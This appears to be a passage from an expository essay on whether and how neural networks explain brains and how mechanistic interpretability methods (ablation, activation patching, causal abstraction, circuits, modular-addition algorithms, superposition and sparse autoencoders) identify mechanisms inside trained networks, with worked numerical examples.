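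Suppose three sites in a brain area respond to a face with activity of 1, 2 and 3, to a second face with 2, 4 and 6, and to a house with 3, 2 and 1. If we measure difference as 1 minus the correlation, the responses to the two faces differ by 0, and the responses to the first face and the house differ by 2, the largest possible value. If we use straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead, the responses to the two faces are about 3.7 apart, but those to the first face and the house are only about 2.8 apart. The results differ because correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, which affects Euclidean distance.

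Grujičić describes a case in which the choice of measure affected a scientific conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues scanned the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each cell prefers a single view. Another was that cells respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The results favoured the single-view hypothesis when analysed with correlation, but did not distinguish between the two hypotheses when analysed with Euclidean distance.

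Grujičić therefore argues that each measure implies a different mechanism shared by the brain and the network. Later areas use the overall strength of the response to tell objects apart in only one of these mechanisms. Researchers rarely ask which property matters for recognising objects, so agreement on either measure doesn't show that a network has the brain's mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) also warns that two populations of neurons may match on standard similarity measures, which show what one can read out of a population, and still have quite different internal organisation.

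This objection to current practice is sound, but it doesn't show that the question is unanswerable. Grujičić suggests checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar errors, and calls intervening on the neurons the gold standard. If experimenters changed the overall strength of the response and recognition stayed the same, they would have good reason to prefer correlation. Such an experiment would test constitutive relevance, much as silencing a neuron in a worm does.

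Grujičić also denies that these networks give even a how-possibly explanation, because they do not narrow down how the brain might represent objects. This claim seems too strong. Some neuroscientists had suspected that models would need feedback connections or the timing of individual spikes to predict responses in the higher visual areas. As Cao and Yamins observe, a network with neither can recognize objects quickly and predict those responses reasonably well, whichever measure of similarity is right.

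### Letting the animals choose the map

Thobani and colleagues, who include Cao and Yamins, try to choose the class of transformations empirically. They define the right class as the strictest one that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A good class should match the same brain area across animals and distinguish different areas.

They tried several classes of map on copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Matching single units to single units was too strict, since it often failed to match a layer to the same layer in another copy. Flexible maps, which were seven-layer networks, matched the same layer across copies but made different layers harder to tell apart. The best maps undid each unit's final nonlinear step, applied a linear map and reapplied the step. An approximate version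 also did best on recordings from mice, while plain linear maps did best on human brain scans.

They also recommend mapping in both directions, and the small networks show why this is useful. A's hidden units account for a third of the variance in B's h₁. But B's hidden units are both zero for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where A's h₁ is 0 and 2, so the best prediction of A's h₁ from B is 1 for every input and accounts for none of its variance. In the human data, mapping brain activity onto the models separated models that had looked alike in the usual direction, from model to brain.

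This answers part of Grujičić's complaint, because the animal data now provide a reason to prefer one map over another. But a property can distinguish V4 from IT in every animal without helping the animal recognise anything. Craver excluded rises in blood flow from the mechanism even though they also follow a regular pattern across brains. Condition (b) of 3M requires causal relations to match, and comparing responses cannot establish this without interventions.

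### What exactly does the network explain?

Craver is one of the nine philosophers and scientists who wrote *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues), where "DNNs" are deep neural networks. They give no yes-or-no answer and call the flat question "ill-posed", because people who disagree about it are often asking different things. They set five conditions for a useful debate:

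- Say what counts as an explanation, and whether it must produce understanding.
- Name the phenomenon. A network may explain how people sort objects into categories but not how they see colour.
- State which features of the model the brain should share. Nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons.
- Ask how much explanatory information the model contains, since a single model rarely explains everything about a phenomenon.
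- If the explanation must be intelligible, say to whom, and whether this applies to the network or to its mapping onto the brain.

The condition about shared features does the most to clarify the dispute. Someone who claims only that the brain processes images in a series of stages need not defend the way the network learned. An experiment by Sexton and Love, which Colaço and colleagues cite, tests the stronger claim that successive layers respond like successive brain areas. Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's layers to see whether the network could still categorise objects. Even with activity from early visual areas, it could do so only when they mapped that activity to a high layer. This counts against the stronger claim but not against the claim that the brain processes images in stages.

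The paper treats explanation as a matter of degree, which suits these networks better than the sharp line in the original version of 3M. But this doesn't solve the mapping problem, because anyone who says which features a network shares with the brain must still specify the transformations under which those features count as the same.

### Language models and human language

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) apply Cao and Yamins's two requirements to large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting what comes next. They conclude that these models offer how-possibly explanations of human language but not yet how-actually ones, which would identify the mechanism people really use. They regard the two kinds of explanation as ends of a continuum.

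A how-possibly explanation can still matter. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, two kinds of token move around a grid until at least, say, a third of each token's neighbours are of its own kind. The tokens end up segregated. The model does not resemble any real city, but it undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. Many linguists hold that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without innate constraints specific to language. A network that learned grammar without such constraints would similarly be a counterexample.

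The evidence so far is mixed. Suzuki and Sugawara cite one study in which many models did poorly on some difficult constructions and often learned natural patterns less easily than patterns found in no human language. In another, the models' judgements generally reflected the hierarchical structure of sentences.

The amount of training also matters. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while standard language models train on thousands of times more. Suzuki and Sugawara count this against the models as how-actually explanations of learning, but it also weakens the how-possibly argument, because the linguists' claim is about what children can learn from limited input. Models trained on at most 100 million words are therefore better evidence. Some of these did about as well on grammar tests as models trained on trillions of words, though many of the best went through the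 same text hundreds or thousands of times. None of this counts against language models as accounts of how adults process sentences, which is a different phenomenon.

Adults reading "The horse raced past the barn fell" slow down at "fell" because they have to reinterpret the sentence. Researchers try to predict such delays from the probability a language model assigns to each word, but Huang and colleagues found that this method consistently underestimates them. Comparisons between language models and brain activity are hard to interpret. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that language models predicted much of the brain's response to sentences, and that even untrained ones had some success. Feghhi and colleagues later reanalysed the same scans and argued that simple properties, such as a sentence's length and a word's position in it, account for much of the fit.

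Vision researchers can test a transformation by checking whether it matches V4 in one animal with V4 in another and distinguishes both from IT. Language researchers have no such reference, because nobody has established a sequence of processing stages for a network's layers to match. In a 2016 survey, neuroscientists disagreed even about the boundaries of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two classic language regions.

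## What counts as a mechanism inside a trained network

To explain a trained network itself mechanistically, researchers have to find its parts, and it isn't obvious that a network has any. Its units are numbers in a program, while the physical parts of the chip that runs the program are transistors.

### Is a network a mechanism at all?

A chip usually computes a whole layer at once by multiplying large tables of numbers. The same transistors may work on one unit now and another a moment later, so no piece of the chip is a unit the way ALML is a cell in the worm. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), considers whether this disqualifies networks as mechanisms. Craver (2007) held that a complete mechanistic explanation specifies every relevant part and operation. A list of layers and weights leaves out the hardware that does the computing.

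Rabiza answers that a network model is a mechanism sketch. It omits the hardware but still restricts what the hardware can be. The first hidden unit in network A, for instance, takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so any device that runs network A needs at least three distinguishable states for that unit, which either voltages or toothed wheels could provide. Rabiza adds that something is a computing mechanism because of the functions of its parts. On this view, even a Turing machine that exists only on paper is a mechanism.

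Calling a network a sketch is misleading because a sketch should improve as someone fills it in, and a full account of the transistors would not help explain why a network mistook an apple for a phone. We still need to know which groups of activations do which jobs, and Rabiza accepts that research on explaining AI can often ignore the hardware. A more direct answer, for any running network, is that its activations are causes by Woodward's standard, whichever transistors hold them. The computer stores each activation in memory, and changing the stored number changes the numbers computed from it.

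Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They contrast this with methods that explain one output at a time. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the picture doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers could explain the error, and predict others like it, after finding units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text. Kästner and Crook recommend decomposition and localization, followed by recomposition, in which researchers rebuild a part by hand to check that they understand it.

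Biologists have not explained the brain this way, but Kästner and Crook argue that networks are easier to study, because researchers know a network's design, training data and weights, and can perform any experiment on it with complete precision. But this access doesn't guarantee that a system divides into parts with separate jobs. Randall Beer had the same access to his simulated agent of 14 neurons, and still could not treat its behaviour as a sum of independent contributions. Kästner and Crook's main example of success is a circuit that detects curves, which involves about 50,000 weights, whereas the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion. They expect patterns to recur within large networks, which would reduce the work, but one circuit is weak evidence that anyone can explain how such a network works as a whole, which is their aim.

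Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to say what this research is looking for. They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** they concern the network itself, not the product built around it with its prompts and tools.
- **Ontic:** they refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
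- **Causal-mechanistic:** they go step by step from input to output without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show them to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the first condition limits what such explanations can cover, since an AI agent's behaviour may depend on its tools or other agents. The second condition causes more difficulty. They believe a network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. But an explanation such as "it adds a and b first" contains no activations. Someone has to decide which activations count as the sum of a and b, and how faithful the explanation is judged to be depends on how freely they may choose.

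### Ablation and activation patching

Craver's three experiments for finding components have close counterparts in work on neural networks. They also correspond to three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, use for saying that some activations represent a property of the input.

| Craver's experiment | Method in a network | Condition for representing a property |
|---|---|---|
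| Activation: make the system do its task and observe the part | Record activations on many inputs | The activations carry information about the property |
| Interference: disable the part and observe the system | Ablation | Removing the information makes the network perform worse |
| Stimulation: drive the part and observe the system | Activation patching | Inserting the information makes the network treat an input as having a property it lacks |

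Recording a network's activations is not enough to identify a mechanism. Researchers often train a **probe**, a small model that predicts a property from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output. Such activations would be like the rise in blood flow during a mental task, which accompanies the processing but does not carry it out.

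In an **ablation**, a researcher runs the network twice on the same input. In the second run, she replaces one activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average over many inputs, and the program computes all later activations from the new value. She then compares the two outputs. This tests the bottom-up half of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole.

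**Activation patching** requires two inputs. The researcher runs the network on the first and stores the activation of interest. She then runs it on the second, replaces the same activation with the stored one, and lets the run finish. In network B, for example, h₁ is 1 on the input (1, 0) and 0 on the input (0, 0), where the output is also 0. If she inserts the stored 1 during the run on (0, 0), the output becomes 1, which indicates that the inputs differ even though both are 0.

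Inserting the value is again a bottom-up intervention. But the two normal runs supply the top-down half of the evidence, because they show that changing the input changes h₁. Patching therefore provides more of the evidence Craver asks for than ablation does. It also partly meets the matching requirement that Craver and colleagues added, because the inserted value is one that arises when the network performs the task.

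An ablation can mislead by putting the network into a state it never normally enters. Suppose a network takes a whole number x from 0 to 4 and has a unit u that is always 5. Its output is

y = max(0, x + u − 5)

which equals x. If a researcher sets u to zero, the output is 0 for every x, and she may conclude that u carries the number through the network. But u is the same whatever x is. Like the heart in Craver's memory example, it has to be in place for the task without responding to it. Replacing u with its average, 5, changes nothing and avoids the mistake.

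Replacing an activation with its average can also create an unusual state. In network A, h₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four inputs, so its average is 0.25, a value it never takes. Inserting 0.25 on the input (0, 0) gives an output of −0.5. Even patching can create an unusual state, by combining activations that are each normal but never occur together. If the researcher takes h₁ = 1 from network B's run on (1, 0) and inserts it during the run on (0, 1), where h₂ is already 1, the output is 2.

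### Matching a network to an algorithm

Ablating or patching a unit may show that it matters without showing what it computes. Geiger and colleagues therefore start from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose a network takes three whole numbers and outputs their sum. Perhaps it computes (a + b) + c, and holds a + b at some location in a middle layer. They test such a hypothesis with an **interchange intervention**, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

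1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and store the state at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, this state stands for 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the state at that location with the stored one.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same change, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs cannot show which two numbers the network adds first. Each number in the second run is 3 more than the matching number in the first, so carrying over any two raises the total by 6. If the stored state instead comes from a run on 4, 6, 9, each possible pair gives a different output.

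| What the location holds | Output with the state from 4, 5, 6 | Output with the state from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

This is why the hypothesis has to hold for every pair of inputs, or in practice for a large sample. Even then, a location that stores a and b separately, for later layers to add, passes the same test as one that stores their sum. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to try replacing a alone, which is possible only if the network has not yet combined a with b.

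**Causal abstraction** is the general relation that these swaps test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper that sets out the theory, proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of variables in the network, and a rule for converting the states of that group into values of the variable. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, there may also be a group of network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

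τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_ω(i)(x)

Here Nᵢ(x) is the complete state of the network after the intervention i, and τ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables. ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, A. Intervening on the network and then translating its state with τ must give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and applying it to the algorithm.

Causal abstraction is a formal counterpart of Kaplan and Craver's 3M constraint. The alignment formalizes condition (a), that variables correspond to components, and the matching interventions formalize condition (b), that dependencies correspond to causal relations. Causal abstraction also settles a point that 3M left vague. Every variable in the algorithm must correspond to something in the network, but much of the network may correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and the algorithm may omit some of the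 network's connections. For example, the location for a + b may receive signals from c if those signals don't affect what the location contributes to the output.

Few real networks meet such a strict condition exactly, so researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called **interchange intervention accuracy**. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logical network that gives the correct answer for all four of its possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each of which can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, making 32 swaps. Six swaps did not give the predicted output, so the accuracy was 81.25 per cent, and the network did not fully match the algorithm even though all its answers were correct.

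A network can encode a variable across units that also encode other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced **distributed alignment search**, which uses gradient descent to find directions in the space of activations that behave like the algorithm's variables. Suppose the variable is the sum of two activations, which are 3 and 1 in one run and 5 and 5 in another. Replacing the first run's sum of 4 with the second run's sum of 10, while keeping the first run's difference of 2, changes the first run's activations to 6 and 4.

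In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum at layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers was more accurate than the hypotheses about the other pairs, but still only partly accurate. They therefore proposed different algorithms for different inputs, and for some inputs proposed no internal steps. A less detailed description is easier to make accurate, so they report how many inputs their description covers as well as how often it is right.

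### Any network, any algorithm

In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses what kinds of map may connect the activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on these maps, causal abstraction can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the same task. They assume that:

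- someone could list the possible inputs one by one;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The first four assumptions are roughly true of many large networks, and the last is true whenever there is a success to explain.

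The adding network shows why. If every input produces a different state, the state produced by 1, 2, 3 identifies those three numbers, even in a layer that has not added anything. A flexible enough map can convert that state into new coordinates, one of which equals a + b. After a swap, the map has to convert the coordinates back into a network state. It can assign them to any state that leads to an output of 12, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one. The map therefore does the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

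In experiments, computers have found such maps. In one task, a small network received four items and had to classify whether the first pair and the last pair either both matched or both differed. Flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent even when the network's weights were random. Linear maps, which were rotations of the activations, fitted the trained network much worse in its third layer than in earlier ones. With flexible maps this difference disappeared, so the results no longer gave any evidence about where the network made the comparisons.

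The same happened with Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm keeps track of the order in which the names occur. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with models of every size when their weights were still random and they could not do the task.

A successful swap is therefore poor evidence unless something limits the map. Sutter and colleagues consider it reasonable to allow only linear maps if there are grounds for thinking that the network encodes the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task, as one would hope. But some networks seem to encode some properties non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss those.

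Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps failed, which suggests they had memorised facts about particular names. This test is informative only if the new inputs differ enough from the training inputs, because the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names.

### When a linear map is still too free

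The problem remains even if the maps must be linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Let g be this unit's activation, −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and let n be an activation that makes the next verb plural when it is above zero. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each.

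Suppose a researcher's map treats the sum g + n as the variable and leaves the difference g − n unchanged. For "the man", the sum is −3 and the difference is −1. For "the woman", the sum is 1. Swapping that sum into the run on "the man" gives g = 0 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although g has no effect on that choice. This happens because the sum combines g, which distinguishes the two inputs, with n, which controls the verb.

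Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, when they tested a more plausible hypothesis. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If the model does so too, inserting the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the model's state where such swaps worked. But the model seems able to add without this part, since removing it lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1 per cent.

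This is a strong reason to run all of Craver's tests. The proposed carry passes the test of stimulation and apparently fails the test of interference, though the failure isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for an ablated component. The case also bears on Kaplan and Craver's argument that explanation supports control, since someone could use this part of the model to control its answers without having found what normally produces them.

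### Thousands of explanations for nine units

Limiting the maps might still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It learned "exclusive or", the task of networks A and B. Méloux and colleagues then used two strategies that researchers apply to large networks.

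The first strategy is to find a **circuit**, a subset of the units and connections, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input. For each circuit they looked for ways to read its units as logical operations. A unit with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs, like h₁ in network A, computes "or" if values above 0.5 count as true, and "and" if only values above 1.5 do. In network A only the first reading fits the output, but in the network Méloux and colleagues studied, an average of 535.8 combinations of readings fitted each circuit, or about 45,500 across the 85 circuits.

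The second strategy starts from an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. At the depth the study considered, there are 56 ways to build "exclusive or" from "and", "or" and "not". The study tested only two of these algorithms and found 159 combinations of a location and a way of reading its activations that gave perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

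As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four operations didn't reduce it further. In a less artificial case, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

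The 159 alignments are more troubling than the total for circuits, because they had already passed the test that causal abstraction recommends. Running a circuit alone amounts to ablating everything else, so it shows that the circuit *can* do the task, not that the intact network relies on it. Several circuits may each be able to do the task because the network has spare capacity. The readings of each circuit also only had to fit normal runs, and swaps might have ruled out many of them.

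### Is there one true decomposition?

One response is to add requirements until few explanations meet them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it includes one more unit than its rival. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it omits. This would rule out an explanation that describes one circuit that works on its own but ignores another that does the same job.

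*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists divide living things into cells, organs or whole animals, depending on the question, without supposing that only one of these divisions is right. Researchers who look for features in language models find more or fewer of them depending on their settings, and often treat this as a defect in the method. Williams and colleagues think it may simply reflect different levels of description. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

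This works well for decompositions that fit together, as an organ and its cells do. It also fits the earlier finding that the right parts of a nerve cell depend on whether one asks about drugs or cuts. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the type of explanation fixed. If a unit computes "or" under one explanation and "and" under another, a difference in level or purpose does not reconcile the two.

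Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the opposite view, that the ideal explanation inside a network is unique. They can still accept much of what Williams and colleagues say, because they think the best explanation for a given person depends on her concepts and on how much precision she needs. The two sides still disagree about explanations that seem to conflict at the same level of precision.

Experiments can settle some of these conflicts. If the disputed unit is set to 1, it is true on the "or" reading and false on the "and" reading, so the two readings may predict different outputs. Other conflicts are only apparent. One can describe the pair of units that grow together either unit by unit or by their sum and difference, and the two descriptions agree about every intervention. If two explanations of a network still agreed about every intervention, including ablations and changes to the parts they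 leave out, Williams and colleagues could accept both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to say that one of them is correct for a reason that no experiment could reveal, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that explanations be falsifiable.

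## How far trained networks have been taken apart

A tiny network can have thousands of explanations, but researchers still hope to find good ones for networks that do something useful. Their clearest success so far is explaining a network that does a simple kind of arithmetic.

### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The researchers wanted to know why such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later get new ones right.

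Their network was a one-layer **transformer**. Transformers, the design behind most language models, combine attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, with layers of ordinary units. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network had learned the following method:

1. Place each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number. On a clock face w is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle.
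2. Add the two angles with the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. Here the sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of w and adds the scores. Suppose a second clock face has 150 degrees between one hour and the next.

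| Hours between c and the right answer | Score with 30° | Score with 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now has only half the score of the right one. The network for addition modulo 113 used five circles.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. Cosines for the five circles explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 ordinary units, 433 closely followed a formula that involved only one circle, and replacing those units' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five circles from the scores, and its loss fell by 70 per cent when they removed nearly everything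 except those circles.

In Simon's terms, this network is nearly decomposable, but its subsystems are circles that each involve dozens of units, so someone who examined the units one by one would have found only waves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition also arranged the numbers in a circle.

### Two algorithms or one?

The second step requires the network to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention so that it could not multiply, and those networks still learned to add.

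They did it by finding the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Both pairs add up to 1, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on a single line through the centre. Other sums have other lines, which divide the face into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the "pizza" and the earlier one the "clock". The pizza's score for an answer c is

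|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are nearly so. On one of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' network, numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite, and the first factor is only 0.03. For the same numbers, the factor is 0.53 and 0.34 on two other circles, so the network can get the answer from those. The network was right for 32.8 per cent of pairs when the researchers kept only one circle, and for 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

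The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can cause it to learn a different algorithm. If so, we cannot infer a network's mechanism from its task, as with networks A and B. But this would not be evidence against decomposition, since both kinds of network divide into circles.

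In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there were ever two algorithms. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with many of their own, and studied all the units that belong to one circle as a group. In the supposed clock network, two numbers captured over 99 per cent of the variation in these units' inputs, and the pattern matched the pizza's midpoints. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

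If they are right, Nanda and colleagues found the right parts but described one step incorrectly, despite their ablations. The ablations could have missed the error because both algorithms use the same circles and give the highest score to the same answer, so removing a circle harms both. However, Zhong and colleagues had also found that the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the pizza network and much less in the clock network. A shared midpoint doesn't explain this difference, so the networks may still differ in how they use it.

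McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of circles would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted this prediction well.

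Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes them, but the choice of description doesn't affect whether a given network adds the angles or finds a midpoint.

Work on modular multiplication shows that how simple a network looks depends on the parts used to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 looks as simple as the networks trained to add, provided the numbers are put in a different order from the usual 1, 2, 3 and so on. Earlier studies described multiplication networks with waves that follow the usual order and needed a great many of them, which suggested that multiplication used a less interpretable algorithm than addition.

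Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 6 by 4, write them as 3³ and 3⁴ and add the exponents. The result is 3⁷, which is 3 modulo 7, the same remainder that 24 leaves. The network arranges the numbers in this order around its circles and then adds their positions, much as someone multiplies with a slide rule. The apparent disorder came from the researchers' choice of waves.

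### More features than units

Networks that handle language must represent far more than a few circles, and many of their units are **polysemantic**, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the number of features a network has to represent. A **feature** here is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular bridge. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers also use the word for whatever represents that property inside the network, often a direction among its activations.

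A network with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. The number of these almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. In **superposition**, a network uses them to represent more features than it has units.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two activations and then recover them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes this kind of model as

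x = Wf

f′ = max(0, Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the values of the features, x the activations and f′ the recovered values. When all five features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and spaced their directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, and each direction has length 1. Before the bias, the recovered values are 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 lowers the neighbours to 0 and the first feature to 0.69.

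If the first and third features are both present, their directions add up to 0.62 in the direction of the second, which lies between them. After the bias, the network's output is 0.31 for the second feature and zero for all the others, so it is wrong about all three. But if the features occur independently, each in 10 per cent of inputs, a given pair occurs together in only 1 per cent, so the network can represent three more features with only a few errors.

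Polysemantic units are a reason not to treat units as parts. Single activations also have no special status in a layer that doesn't apply a fixed function to each one separately. An engineer could rotate all of that layer's activations together and adjust the next weights to compensate, and the network would compute exactly the same thing.

However, superposition doesn't show that networks decompose into features. Elhage and colleagues call decomposition a hypothesis, and they define it strictly, requiring that the meaning of one feature not depend on the values of the others. This requirement is close to the atomism that Burnston criticised in neuroscience. The experiments on small networks can't test the hypothesis, because the researchers built five separate features into the data.

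### Looking for the directions

In a language model, nobody knows the features in advance. Researchers look for them with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its loss is typically

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and f₁, f₂ and so on for the numbers in the list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises large values in the list, and λ sets how much this matters.

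On the pentagon, a state of length 1 in the second direction could come from the second feature alone, with a value of 1, or from the first and third together, with values of 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so the autoencoder will represent the state with the second feature alone. This is usually correct, because single features are more common than pairs. But the autoencoder will do the same when the first and third features are present, which is the same mistake the network made.

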